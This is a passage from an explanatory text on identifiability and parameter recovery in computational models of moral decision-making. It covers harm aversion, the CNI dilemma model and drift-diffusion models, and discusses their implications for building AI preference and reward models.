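The harm-aversion model makes the problem easy to see. In that model, the chance that someone with harm aversion κ and choice consistency β accepts Δs extra shocks to a stranger for Δm extra money depends only on βV, where V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs. Suppose an experimenter always offers one unit of money per shock, so that Δs = Δm in every trial. Then:

βV = β(1 − 2κ)Δm

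Only the product β(1 − 2κ) affects the choices. It equals 0.4 for someone with κ = 0.3 and β = 1, and also for someone with κ = 0.4 and β = 2, who cares more about the stranger and chooses more consistently.

| Offer | P(accept) if κ = 0.3, β = 1 | P(accept) if κ = 0.4, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit for 1 shock | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 units for 3 shocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 1 unit for 2 shocks | 0.52 | 0.40 |
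| 1 unit for 4 shocks | 0.38 | 0.12 |

The experimenter made only offers like those in the top two rows, where the columns agree exactly, so both sets of values fit equally well and have the same held-out accuracy. But at one unit for two shocks, a person with κ = 0.3 would usually accept and a person with κ = 0.4 would usually refuse. An AI system answering for a participant could accept or refuse that offer, depending on which set the software happened to report.

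High accuracy doesn't show that a model's parameters can be recovered from choices. An earlier harm-aversion model, in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, correctly predicted 84% of choices in one study and 85% in another. Any other parameter values that gave the same predictions would have been just as accurate.

The trials fail because they all ask the same question. Every offer has an indifference point, the value of κ at which a person would be equally happy to accept or refuse:

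κ* = Δm / (Δm + Δs)

When Δs = Δm, this is always 0.5, so the answers show little more than whether κ is above or below 0.5. *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making* uses the same idea, placing each trial on a scale of κ.

We can also write the model with a separate weight for each quantity, β(1 − κ) for money and βκ for shocks. If money and shocks always rise together, the choices depend only on the difference between the weights. If they vary separately, the choices determine both weights. β is then the sum of the weights, and κ is the shock weight divided by β. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* estimated the sensitivities to money and shocks separately, alongside κ.

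### Too little data, or the wrong kind

The equal-offers experiment is a case of structural non-identifiability. Different parameter values give exactly the same probabilities for every trial, so more answers to the same trials would not help, but new kinds of trial would. The Moral Machine models of individual voters had a similar problem. Each model had more weights than answers to estimate them from, so a voter's own answers could not determine a single set of weights, however consistently that voter chose.

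Sometimes the redundancy is in the formula itself, so no trial can remove it. In the kidney model, doubling all the feature weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so researchers usually fix β at 1. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* (Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same redundancy in a model of how people value rewards, punishments and efforts such as climbing five flights of stairs. The model gives each item a hidden value, and three scaling factors turn these values into ratings, choices between two items, and yes-or-no answers. Multiplying all the values by some number and dividing the scaling factors by the same number leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

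Jaffré and colleagues kept the scaling factors anyway because removing any of them made the hidden values less accurate, but they warn against interpreting the factors. This is reasonable as long as the model is only used to predict choices. The arbitrary scale becomes a problem when a system adds scores up. If an allocation program sums two people's scores for each option, doubling one person's scores gives that person twice as much influence, even though nobody's choices have changed.

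A model's parameters are practically non-identifiable when different values predict different choices, but the differences are too small for the experiment to detect. Suppose a person has κ = 0.3 and β = 1, which gives a weight on shocks (βκ) of 0.3. Every offer adds one unit of money. The extra shocks, measured in units of ten, amount to 0.9 units in 50 trials and 1.1 units in another 50. The person will accept about 61% of the milder offers and 59% of the harsher ones. The standard error of the estimated weight is about 2.0, nearly seven times the weight itself. If the extra shocks instead amount to one unit in half the trials and five in the other half, the acceptance rates are 60% and 31%, and the standard error falls to about 0.1. Matching that precision with the original offers would take about 38,000 trials.

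One-sided answers cause the same difficulty. Suppose someone with β = 2 refuses all 20 offers of one unit of money for five shocks. The model gives this record a probability of 0.90 if κ = 0.6 and almost 1 if κ = 0.9, so these refusals barely help distinguish the two values. Yet offsetting one shock takes 1.5 units of money at κ = 0.6 and nine at κ = 0.9.

### The recovery test

Parameter recovery can expose both problems, and researchers can run it before they recruit anyone. They simulate data from known parameter values, fit the model to those data and check whether the estimates match the known values. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a widely used tutorial, describes the procedure. For the money-and-shocks experiment, it would go like this.

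The researcher starts by choosing realistic values of κ and β for several hundred simulated participants. The values should cover the range found by fitting the model to real data, if such data exist, or as wide a range as possible if the model is new. A program then takes each simulated participant through the actual experiment, with the same offers and number of trials. On each trial it calculates the probability of accepting and uses that probability to draw an answer at random. The researcher fits the model to these answers as if they came from people, and compares the recovered values with the true ones.

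The average error shows bias, a tendency for estimates to come out too high or too low. A plot of recovered against true values shows how closely they agree and whether the agreement breaks down for some range of values. Comparing the recovered parameters with each other is also important. If κ and β were unrelated in the simulated participants but are correlated after fitting, they are trading off, with an error in one compensating for an error in the other. In the equal-offers experiment, a participant with κ = 0.3 and β = 1 might be fitted with κ = 0.4 and β = 2, or with κ = 0.45 and β = 4.

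Simulating far more trials than any person could complete helps to tell the two kinds of non-identifiability apart. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* reports a simulation with 25,000 trials per participant, in which the correlation between true and recovered values was above 0.97 for all six parameters. With a realistic 200 trials, the correlation for one parameter fell to 0.85. That parameter was therefore identifiable in principle, and the drop was due to the smaller sample. If the correlation had stayed low at 25,000 trials, collecting more of the same data would not have helped.

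Jaffré and colleagues instead compared recovery with and without noise. When they simulated 1,000 participants with realistic noise, the correlations between the true and recovered scaling factors were 0.91, 0.57 and 0.04, as one might expect from a redundant model. The correlation was about 0.9 for a participant's average value for rewards, punishments or efforts. The fitting procedure assumed in advance roughly how large the values were, which probably helped to fix the scale. For the spread of a participant's values across items, the correlation was only 0.42 to 0.46. Noise explained only part of this poor recovery, because the correlation was still just over 0.5 when the simulated participants answered without any noise.

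### Why a high correlation is not enough

Most papers summarise recovery with a correlation, which doesn't detect some kinds of bias. Suppose the true values of κ are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the recovered values are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The correlation is 1, so a psychologist could use the recovered values to rank participants correctly by harm aversion. But someone with κ = 0.8 needs four units of money to offset a shock, and the recovered value of 0.7 implies only 2.3. A system that used the recovered value to act for this person would accept three units for one shock, an offer the person would usually refuse.

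The correlation also depends on how much κ varies among the simulated participants. If the typical error in κ is 0.1 and the true values have a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation will be about 0.95. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the same error gives a correlation of about 0.71. A researcher can therefore raise the correlation by simulating an unrealistically varied population, without estimating anyone's κ more precisely.

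Recovery can also fail for some parameter values even when the overall figure is good. In the tutorial's example, a learning model chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines. Recovery of its choice consistency, β, was best between 1 and 10. Large values are harder to recover because raising β further hardly changes the choices. Estimates of the learning rate also became less reliable when β was outside the range of 1 to 10.

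### Two moral models with different results

In *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026) studied whether people cheat more after learning that others cheat. Participants in a brain scanner reported die rolls and could earn more by reporting the wrong number. They made 150 such choices, 100 of them while also learning to predict the reports of a mostly honest or a mostly dishonest computer-simulated group. Participants cheated 55% of the time at first, 60% while learning about the mostly honest group and 70% while learning about the mostly dishonest one.

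The simplest model in the study gives cheating a fixed moral cost:

value of cheating = α × extra money + δ

Here α is the weight on money, and δ is usually negative because it represents the moral cost. A choice-consistency parameter β turns this value into a probability. As written, the formula is redundant in the same way as the kidney model, because doubling α and δ and halving β leaves every probability the same. The software still reported one answer because it also used priors, which are assumptions about which values are likely before any data are considered. When a formula is redundant, the answer depends partly on the priors.

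Benistant and colleagues simulated 2,800 datasets, 100 for each of the 28 participants they modelled, and found relatively weak recovery of both δ and β. Their full model adds a conformity term, a parameter γ multiplied by the learned probability that others would cheat (or, with the honest group, would be honest). In this model, they recovered γ relatively well, but not the parameter for noise in participants' predictions of others. They suggest that participants learned each group's habits so quickly, within about ten trials, that later predictions added little information. They describe the recovery of β in the full model as good in one place and limited in another.

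The study's main conclusion depends on γ, which averaged 0.47 with the dishonest group and about zero with the honest one, so the less reliably recovered parameters affect it less. A developer building a training target would probably care more about δ, which is meant to measure how much a person minds cheating, and would have less reason to trust it. Benistant and colleagues also report that people with stronger moral costs tended to choose more consistently. The fitting procedure might produce the same correlation from simulated participants who have no such tendency, and this would need to be checked before treating the correlation as a fact about people.

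Recovery was much better in *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*. The 53 participants rated the moral severity of 73 pictures, then saw pairs of them and chose the one showing the worse violation. Each person made 160 of these moral choices and 160 choices about which picture was larger. The drift rate was the difference between a pair's ratings multiplied by a scaling parameter specific to each person. The researchers simulated 20 datasets per person from the fitted values. For the moral choices, the correlations between the original and recovered values were 0.89 for the scaling parameter, 0.83 for the threshold, and 0.99 for the time spent on seeing the pictures and pressing the key.

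Response times are a large part of the reason. In a drift-diffusion model with no initial bias, the chance of a correct choice depends only on the threshold a multiplied by the drift rate v:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−av))

A hasty person with a = 1 and v = 2 is right 88% of the time, and so is a cautious person with a = 2 and v = 1. From choices alone, nobody could tell them apart. But the average time they need to decide is:

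average decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(av / 2)

This is about 0.19 seconds for the hasty person and 0.76 seconds for the cautious one, so response times separate two parameters that choices cannot. It also helped that the researchers used four levels of difficulty, from pairs rated 28 points apart to pairs rated only 4 points apart. However, the study measured recovery by correlation, so the figures do not rule out a consistent bias.

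### The same model with different questions

The clearest evidence that recovery depends on the questions comes from choices between money now and more money later. Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023), in *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, tested 11 models with the questions from three earlier experiments. They simulated 10,000 sets of answers for each model in each experiment. The two simplest models each have only two parameters: a discount rate k, which measures how fast money loses value with delay, and choice consistency.

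One experiment used a 27-item questionnaire that is standard in research on addiction and self-control. For the two simplest models, the correlations between true and recovered parameter values were between 0.33 and 0.51. Another experiment offered choices between $100 now and a larger amount later, using every combination of 20 amounts and 19 delays, for a total of 380 choices. The correlations for the same two models were then between 0.85 and 0.98. The parameters of more complicated models were recovered less well, and three of these models had at least one parameter with a correlation below 0.1 even with 380 choices.

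Recovery was surprisingly poor in the remaining experiment, even though it had 300 questions per person. For most of the models whose parameters had been recovered well with 380 questions, higher true values of at least one parameter now tended to give lower estimates. The original researchers had tailored the questions to each participant to bring out particular effects, and in two of the three sets of questions, most participants chose the same option at least 85% of the time. Ballard and colleagues suggest that these one-sided answers left many combinations of parameters about equally plausible, as in the example of the person who refused every offer.

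They conclude that researchers have to check whether a model's parameters can be recovered from answers to the exact questions they plan to use. A developer who fits a published moral model to a new survey can't rely on the recovery results from the original experiment.

### Remedies and their costs

The best remedy is usually to choose better trials. Researchers can simulate people with different parameter values and keep the trials on which the simulated choices differ. *A computational account of how individuals resolve the dilemma of dirty money* used 42 money-and-shocks trials, each built around the indifference point of a simulated agent, for a task in which participants judged how blameworthy the harmful option was. Spreading indifference points over the plausible range of κ avoids asking the same question repeatedly. An adaptive experiment also updates the estimates after each answer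 and picks the question expected to be most informative. But these questions are informative only if the model is roughly right. A set chosen to measure κ precisely may leave out the unusual cases that would show that people don't trade money against pain at a fixed rate.

Pooling helps when each person has given few answers. A hierarchical model assumes that everyone's parameters come from a common distribution, and estimates the distribution and the individual parameters together. This reduces noise, but it also pulls unusual people's estimates towards the average. Suppose the group has an average κ of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the estimate from one participant's answers alone is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.2. The pooled estimate for this participant is 0.48. That is the best guess if the participant belongs to such a group, but it would largely erase a sincerely held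 minority view, which is a serious drawback for a training target meant to represent disagreement.

A pooled model may recover the group's parameters well and individuals' parameters badly, so it makes sense to test both, as *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior* did. Pooling can also create the similarities a researcher is looking for. The study that compared moral and perceptual choices tested whether people who were cautious in one task were cautious in the other, so it fitted every person and condition separately to avoid this problem.

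Response times add information without requiring more questions, but they are useful only if the drift-diffusion account of a decision is roughly right. This is plausible when people respond to familiar pictures within a three-second limit, but much less so when they read a paragraph about two kidney patients, because a slow answer may only mean slow reading.

Ballard and colleagues also suggest fixing some parameters in advance. This always makes the remaining estimates look more precise, but if the fixed value is wrong, they will be wrong too. In the equal-offers experiment, a researcher who sets β to 1 will estimate κ = 0.3 for a person whose true values are κ = 0.4 and β = 2. Collecting more data will make this estimate look more certain without correcting it.

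### What a successful recovery takes for granted

Good recovery does not guarantee that a parameter measures what its name suggests. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) had 548 people complete five common decision tasks. With pooled models, nearly all the parameters recovered well, and the weakest had a correlation of 0.46. But parameters that supposedly measured the same thing in different tasks were mostly unrelated. The strongest link between two choice-consistency parameters had a size of only 0.23, or about 0.35 when the researchers fitted both tasks together to allow for measurement noise. A person's consistency in one task was therefore a poor predictor of their consistency in another.

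Poor recovery does not prove that a model is false. Ballard and colleagues point out that a complicated model may describe people's choices better than a simple one even if nobody can estimate its parameters reliably. A recovery test checks whether the estimates are meaningful, given the model and the questions.

The test assumes that the model is true, because the model produces the simulated answers, which is why the tutorial calls successful recovery a best case. Suppose a participant refuses any offer of more than five shocks, whatever the money, and accepts everything else. If a survey's offers are all around 5 units of money, the fitted κ will be about 0.5. If they are around 15 units, the participant still switches from accepting to refusing at about five shocks, but κ will be about 0.75. Both surveys could pass a recovery test, since none of the simulated participants would follow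 such a rule. A system trained on either estimate would predict that this person would allow twenty shocks for enough money.

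## A moral psychology model that fits while its assumptions fail

The CNI model of moral dilemmas usually fits well, but later experiments contradicted one of its assumptions. Gawronski and colleagues published it in 2017 to fix a weakness of trolley problems, which ask whether to kill one person to save five. Someone who refuses may be following a norm against killing or may simply prefer to do nothing, while someone who agrees may want to save the most lives or may not mind killing.

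### Three parameters and four dilemmas

The model applies its three probabilities in order. A person follows the consequences with probability C. If they don't, they follow a moral norm with probability N. If they follow neither, they do nothing with probability I. An I of 0.5 means no preference between acting and doing nothing.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, in *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, illustrate the four versions of each dilemma with a doctor who can make a vaccine only by infecting 100 people, all of whom will die. The vaccine will save either 500 lives or 100. In two versions the doctor decides whether to infect the 100 people, which a norm forbids. In the other two, the plan is already to infect them and the doctor can veto it, which the same norm demands. If r = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I), the model predicts:

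| Action | Consequences favour | Norm favours | P(action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infect 100 to save 500 | acting | not acting | C + r |
| Infect 100 to save 100 | not acting | not acting | r |
| Veto killing 100 to save 100 | acting | acting | C + (1 − C)N + r |
| Veto killing 100 to save 500 | not acting | acting | (1 − C)N + r |

(The published example has the two veto versions the other way round, which doesn't match the model's equations and is presumably a slip.)

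Under an invariance assumption, a parameter keeps the same value across conditions. The CNI model makes two important assumptions of this kind, that C is the same in all four versions and that N is the same whether the norm forbids an action or demands one. Most models make similar assumptions. The harm-aversion model, for example, uses one κ per person for both small and large payments.

### What a perfect fit can hide

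When researchers pool everyone's answers, they have four action rates and three parameters, so the data can contradict the model in essentially one way. The first rate minus the second must equal the third minus the fourth, because in the model both differences equal C. If the differences are 0.30 and 0.20, the model cannot match both. If they are equal, some set of parameter values will match all four rates exactly, as long as people act more often when the consequences favour acting and when the norm requires it.

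This check doesn't test whether N is constant. Take an invented population in which C = 0.3 and I = 0.5, but N is 0.8 when the norm forbids an action and 0.2 when it demands one. These people would act in 37%, 7%, 72% and 42% of the four versions. The difference under each norm is 30 points, so the standard model fits perfectly, with N = 0.5 and I = 0.8. A psychologist would conclude that these people strongly prefer inaction, although they have no such preference. If we swap the two norm strengths, the model still fits perfectly, but I comes out at 0.2, which looks like a bias towards action.

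The same thing happens with any two norm strengths, because the standard model can always absorb them into a weighted average:

fitted N = I × N(demands) + (1 − I) × N(forbids)

More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. Parameter recovery would not reveal it either, because every simulated participant would have a single N.

The mistake would matter if a developer regarded inaction bias as a human error and removed it by setting I to 0.5 in the fitted model. The predicted rate of infecting 100 people to save 100 would then rise from 7% to 17.5%. But the 7% did not reflect any inaction bias, so the correction would only change the training target to favor killing more often when it saves no lives on balance.

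### The dispute over the dilemmas

In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2020) gave reasons to expect the two norms to differ in strength. They argued that the norm against killing is much stronger than the norm to stop someone else from killing. Overruling another person's decision can also hurt that person's feelings or weaken lines of authority, and the model does not account for these effects. They also objected to treating a preference for inaction as separate from moral norms, because "first, do no harm" is a moral norm that recommends inaction whenever acting would hurt someone.

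Their other main worry was answers that go against both the norm and the consequences. In one of the original studies, people approved of acting in 29% of cases where both opposed it, and disapproved in 32% of cases where both favoured it. The CNI model attributes such answers to a general preference for action or inaction. Baron and Goodwin suspected that many participants had understood the dilemmas differently from the researchers.

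The researchers gave 100 people two of the original dilemmas, about a ransom and a contagious virus, along with three new ones. They also asked which option had the better outcome and which one a moral rule favoured. For the original dilemmas, 26% to 40% of answers went against both the better outcome and the moral rule as the researchers had classified them, compared with 4% to 9% by the participants' own classifications. In the virus dilemma, for instance, some participants wanted to quarantine the infected student, which was not one of the choices.

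The second set of figures probably makes people look more consistent than they were. Participants seem to have adjusted their views of the norm or the outcome to suit their choice, or their choice to suit those views. When the norm and the outcome were meant to conflict but a participant thought they agreed, both supported the participant's choice 94% of the time. People who answered quickly also gave more answers that went against both considerations, so carelessness partly explains those answers.

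Gawronski and colleagues replied that the model describes patterns in people's answers, not whether they consciously think of a norm. They argued that the model should fit badly if participants did not answer as though they accepted the researchers' classification, but it had fitted well in 21 of 23 published studies. They found that the norm had not influenced answers to the ransom dilemma as intended, but leaving that dilemma out changed the statistical significance of only one result in 24. They agreed that putting C before N in the tree was arbitrary, but reported that reversing the order did not change the direction of any result.

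They also accepted that the two kinds of norm may differ in strength, and argued that the difference between N and I captures this. In a sense it does, because the weak demand to act in the invented population shows up as a high I. But the parameter I then no longer measures a general preference for doing nothing, and a reader who sees only the fitted values cannot tell whether that preference or the weak demand produced the high I.

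Baron and Goodwin (2021), in a reply also titled *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, conceded that the model fits the data fairly well but pointed out that its parameter estimates could still be wrong. In one of their examples, the rates of action in the four versions are 50%, 10%, 90% and 50%, which gives N = 0.67 and I = 0.5. If the norm demanding action is weaker, so that the last two rates drop by 20 points, the model still fits perfectly, but N falls to 0.33 and I rises to 0.75 even though people's preference for inaction has not changed.

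Another example shows how much the model relies on answers that look like mistakes. A health provider can offer all its members a cheap cancer test that saves 1,000 lives, or offer a randomly chosen half of them a better test that saves 1,100. Suppose half the respondents insist on equal treatment and half choose whichever test saves more lives. When one test both treats members equally and saves more lives, almost everyone picks it. The model then gives C = 0.5 and N = 1, and I cannot be estimated because nobody reaches the last step. With N first in the tree, the same answers give N = 0.5 and C = 1. Clearer dilemmas would therefore reduce what the model can measure and make its estimates depend more on the arbitrary order of its steps.

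This is a serious objection to interpreting the parameters as separate psychological processes. It matters less for the simple comparisons between versions, which do not depend on the order of the tree.

### Testing the assumption with a third answer

Klauer and others had already found that the invariance assumptions of related models of memory, colour naming and racial bias failed. Those of the CNI model were harder to test because four action rates cannot determine seven unknowns (four values of C, two of N and one of I).

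Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer solved this by letting participants skip a dilemma when they were undecided. In their extended model, a person who follows neither the consequences nor the norm skips with probability S, and otherwise acts or does nothing as in the original model. Each version of a dilemma now has three possible answers, whose proportions must sum to one, so two of them are free. The four versions together give eight free proportions, enough to estimate the seven unknowns and S.

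The invented population shows why this works. If S = 0.2, these people would skip 2.8% of the dilemmas where the norm forbids acting and 11.2% of those where it requires acting. A model with a single C and a single N predicts the same skip rate in all four versions, so it could no longer fit. The false inaction bias would also disappear. These people act twice as often as they skip when both considerations oppose acting, and they choose inaction twice as often as they skip when both favour acting. Because the two ratios are equal, I must be 0.5.

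Both invariance assumptions failed in the first experiment, in which 486 people judged ten scenarios in all four versions. N was 0.16 higher when the norm required action than when it forbade it, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.27. C was close to zero when the norm required action and the consequences weighed against it, and between 0.10 and 0.14 higher in the other three versions.

The difference in N was the opposite of what Baron and Goodwin had predicted. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer suggest that offering someone a veto hints that something is wrong with the plan. They also suspect that the low value of C comes from the wording. To follow the consequences in that version, a participant has to say that it is not acceptable to veto the infection, and many people may misread the double negative. If so, a system trained on the low C would underestimate how much people care about the number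 of lives.

The eight-parameter model's fit is unimpressive in itself, because the model has as many parameters as the pooled data have free proportions and should come close to almost any plausible result. The researchers' hierarchical analysis makes the comparison more demanding. It estimates all eight values for each person, so the model also has to account for how people differ and how their tendencies correlate. The estimated log-likelihood of answers left out of the fit was about 80 higher for the eight-parameter version than for the version with one C and one N, with a standard error of 15.

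That is good evidence against the equal values, but it doesn't show that the larger model is correct. In this experiment even the larger model failed to reproduce the average answers fully, or the variation between people.

The researchers repeated the test with 1,040 people. They told one group that people typically skip at most 10% of the time and the other that people typically skip at least 25%. The first group skipped 3.9% of the dilemmas and the second skipped 12.8%. S was the only parameter that clearly differed between the groups, as expected if S measures willingness to skip. The eight-parameter version again had the best predictive score in both groups. This time it reproduced the average answers, but still not the variation between people.

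The extended model assumes that S is the same in all four versions, so it might have replaced one false assumption with another. To check this, the researchers also used this experiment to fit a model with four values of S but only one C and one N. It did better than the model with a single value of each, but worse than the one with separate values of C and N.

The failed assumptions had little effect on the conclusions in these data. The restricted and unrestricted versions gave broadly similar averages and similar relationships with gender and psychopathic traits. But as Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer point out, the assumptions could matter more in other datasets, and the standard model provides no way to check whether they do.

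Researchers can test other models in much the same way. They list the parameters that the model holds constant and work out whether changing each one would spoil the fit. If it would not, they need a new kind of question or answer to test whether that parameter is constant. The harm-aversion model is easier to test, because a researcher can estimate κ separately from small and large payments. This check would catch the participant in the earlier example, who refuses any offer of more than five shocks, because the estimated κ would rise with the payments.

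### A model with room for conflict

The CNI model cannot represent a person who feels torn. Whenever the person attends to the consequences, the consequences alone determine the choice, and the person is equally likely to be undecided whether or not the norm conflicts with the consequences. *Norm conflicts and morality* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, 2026) proposes a Conflict model that changes this for the two versions of a dilemma in which the norm and the consequences disagree.

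In these versions, the person notices the conflict with probability Con and resolves it with probability Res. A person who resolves it follows the consequences with probability C / (C + N) and the norm otherwise. A person who cannot resolve it skips the dilemma. Anyone who doesn't notice the conflict answers as in the earlier model, so the total probability of skipping is:

P(skip) = Con(1 − Res) + (1 − Con)(1 − C)(1 − N)S

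The researchers also rewrote the dilemmas to meet some of Baron and Goodwin's objections. Every scenario now set one life against five, except where the benefit was meant to be trivial. In the veto versions, the plan came from the participant's own assistant, so reversing it didn't mean defying a colleague or a superior. Each scenario came in two forms, with the death as the means of saving the others in one and a side effect in the other.

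In the first experiment, which analysed 769 people, the Conflict model had better predictive scores than both earlier models but still required separate values of C and N. Wherever the two values of N clearly differed, the norm was again stronger when it required action. The researchers now suggest that people object to an assistant planning a death on their behalf. This is plausible, but it differs from the earlier paper's explanation, and neither paper tested its own.

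The new model also makes the earlier estimates less certain. If people skip because they feel torn, a model without conflict can match the skip rates only by adjusting C and N, and some of the differences in its estimates may come from this adjustment. The differences remained in the Conflict model, so they are more likely to be real, but their exact size depends on which explanation of skipping is right.

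Two further experiments tested whether the new parameters measure what their names suggest. The first, a preregistered study of 1,013 participants, again encouraged one group to skip and discouraged the other. Encouragement raised the skip rate from 2% to 13% when the norm and the consequences conflicted, but by only about one percentage point when they agreed. Res was lower in the encouraged group, as predicted. S also changed slightly, although the instructions were designed not to affect it.

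After every dilemma, participants rated how torn they felt. The researchers correlated each person's Con with the difference between that person's ratings for conflicting and non-conflicting dilemmas. The correlation was 0.34 in the group encouraged to skip and 0.13 in the other group. Con is therefore somewhat related to felt conflict, but it would poorly predict how torn any particular person feels.

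The other validation study compared answer formats. About half of its 605 participants could skip, and the rest had only the two original options. The CNI model failed to reproduce the average answers even in the two-option format for which Gawronski and colleagues designed it. The Conflict model reproduced the average answers in the three-option format, but not the variation between people.

This supports the Conflict model less than it seems to, because the two models were fit to different data and the Conflict model had 14 parameters for 16 free proportions, whereas the CNI model had five for eight. The CNI model's failure is harder to dismiss. Earlier studies that pooled all the answers tested it with only one degree of freedom per group. This one had three, because the fit used a single I for deaths that were a means and deaths that were a side effect. The result doesn't show which of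 the assumed equalities was wrong. Participants who could skip were more confident when they did choose, which suggests that some forced choices come from people who would rather not answer.

In the three experiments, a minority of participants also apparently mixed up the two options in the veto versions. When the norm and the consequences both favoured a veto, these participants gave most of the answers against it, at a rate 63 percentage points higher than everyone else's. The standard CNI model would treat their mistake as weak concern for norms and consequences, or as a preference for inaction. A developer who fitted a model to their answers would be training an AI system partly on responses to misread questions.

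### What the four versions add to trolley problems

Despite its faults, the CNI design can distinguish people whom a standard trolley problem cannot. The trolley problem is only the first of the four versions, so it measures only C + r. Someone with C = 0.3, N = 0.8 and I = 0.5 would agree to the sacrifice 37% of the time. So would someone with C = 0, N = 0.26 and I = 0.5, who ignores how many people survive. If we ask both about a killing that brings no net benefit, the first person agrees 7% of the time and the second still agrees 37% of the time. This comparison uses only actions that the norm forbids, so it holds whether or not a norm demanding action is equally strong.

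In studies with ordinary trolley problems, people with more psychopathic traits are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, which could look like concern for the greater good. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer used all four versions and found that these people paid less attention to both consequences and norms (the traits correlated at −0.44 with C and −0.67 with N). Some of this may be carelessness, since people with more of these traits also spent less time on the task and careless reading lowers both parameters. Even so, a reward model trained only on trolley answers could represent these participants as concerned with saving lives, which their other answers do not support.

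The case is weaker for findings that depend on I. Earlier researchers found that people make fewer sacrifices when a second task occupies their attention, and concluded that weighing consequences takes mental effort. Gawronski and colleagues used the CNI model to argue that the second task left C unchanged and raised I, the preference for inaction. But Baron and Goodwin found that the effect came largely from a single dilemma. I is also the parameter that unequal norms distort without worsening the model's fit. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a skip option and separate values of N to find out whether the second task makes people more reluctant to act.

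## When different models fit the same choices

In the CNI model, unequal norms and a preference for inaction could produce the same action rates. Whole models can be just as hard to tell apart, because one model can fit data that a different process produced. This is called model mimicry. Two models are exactly equivalent if they give the same probability to every possible choice, so no amount of choice data could separate them. They are nearly equivalent on a set of questions if their predictions barely differ there, even though other questions would separate them easily.

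Two different models can easily predict nearly the same choices. Suppose a kidney survey describes patients by their number of dependents (0, 1 or 2) and the decades of life they would gain (1, 2 or 3). One participant cares whether a patient has dependents, but not how many. Having any adds 1.5 to the patient's score, each decade adds 1, and the participant's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A weighted model must assign every dependent the same value, and the best-fitting one assigns about 0.72 per dependent and 0.95 per decade.

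These patients form 36 pairs. The weighted model and the participant's true rule favour opposite patients in only two of them, and in those two the participant is close to undecided (62% to 38%). If all pairs are equally common, the true rule predicts 76% of the choices and the weighted model 75%. But suppose the participant must now choose between a patient with five dependents who would gain one decade and a patient with one dependent who would gain three. The participant picks the patient with one dependent 88% of the time, while the weighted model predicts 27%.

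### An exact equivalence

In the simplest case, the drift-diffusion model predicts exactly the same choices as the Bradley-Terry model, even though the first describes a decision process and the second is only a formula.

We can see why by treating the build-up of evidence as a series of small steps. Each step moves the evidence one unit, towards patient A with probability p or towards patient B with probability 1 − p. The person starts at zero, with no bias, and chooses a patient once the evidence is n units ahead for that patient.

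Any sequence of steps that ends with A contains n more steps towards A than towards B. Reversing every step gives a mirror-image sequence that ends with B. The sequence ending with A is more probable than its mirror image by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ⁿ, and this factor is the same for every such pair. Adding up all the sequences therefore gives:

P(A) / P(B) = (p / (1 − p))ⁿ

log[P(A) / P(B)] = n × log[p / (1 − p)]

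If the log-odds of each step are k times the difference between the patients' scores, the log-odds of the final choice are nk times that difference. This is the Bradley-Terry model with choice consistency β = nk. In the continuous version, with drift v, one unit of noise and thresholds at +b and −b, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)).

Researchers therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether a person is accumulating evidence at all. They also cannot separate the threshold from the drift, as with the hasty and cautious people described earlier. For models whose drift is a weighted sum of features, *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) shows that choices alone let researchers estimate only the product of each weight and the threshold.

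The equivalence requires the person to start midway between the two thresholds. Otherwise, the mirror-image argument fails and the choice probabilities no longer follow the same formula.

### What response times add

Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, the drift-diffusion model predicts how long decisions take, with stronger preferences leading to faster ones. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, turn this into a method for training reward models. If we code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and set the thresholds at +1 and −1, the model implies:

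score difference = average choice / average decision time

Decision times help most when people nearly always agree. Suppose 99.5% of people choose the better option in one question and 99.9% in another. The score differences are 2.65 and 3.45, and the average decision times are 0.37 and 0.29. At the usual 5% significance level, detecting the difference would take about 1,400 answers to each question using choices, but only about 40 using decision times. Sawarni and colleagues prove a general version of this for weighted-feature models. As the true scores grow, the error of an estimate based only on choices grows exponentially faster than the error of their method.

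Response times can also reveal disagreement that pooled choices hide. Suppose 70% of respondents mildly prefer patient A, with a drift of 0.5, and 30% strongly prefer patient B, with a drift of −2. About 52% of their choices favour A, so a Bradley-Terry model of the pooled choices ranks A slightly higher, as it would if everyone were almost indifferent. But the average drift is −0.25, which favours B. If everyone had the same drift, choices of A and B would take equally long on average. Here, choices of B take an average of 0.65 units of time and choices of A take 0.92, because most choices of B come from people who feel strongly.

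*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use response times to recover the average preference in such cases, even if each anonymous person answers only one question. On simulated data and on real choices between sooner and later payments, this method did as well as one given the true threshold, while the method using only choices stayed biased even with more data. Whether an AI system should follow the average strength of preference or the majority is a separate moral question.

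These methods replace one untestable assumption with others that researchers can at least examine. Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same threshold, so a group of unusually cautious people could look like a group with weak preferences. Sawarni and colleagues assume that the time people need to take in the question is known, though they acknowledge that in language tasks it may depend on the text. Developers also rarely have response times, because the standard datasets for training language models on human preferences do not include them.

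### A model designed to match how people decide

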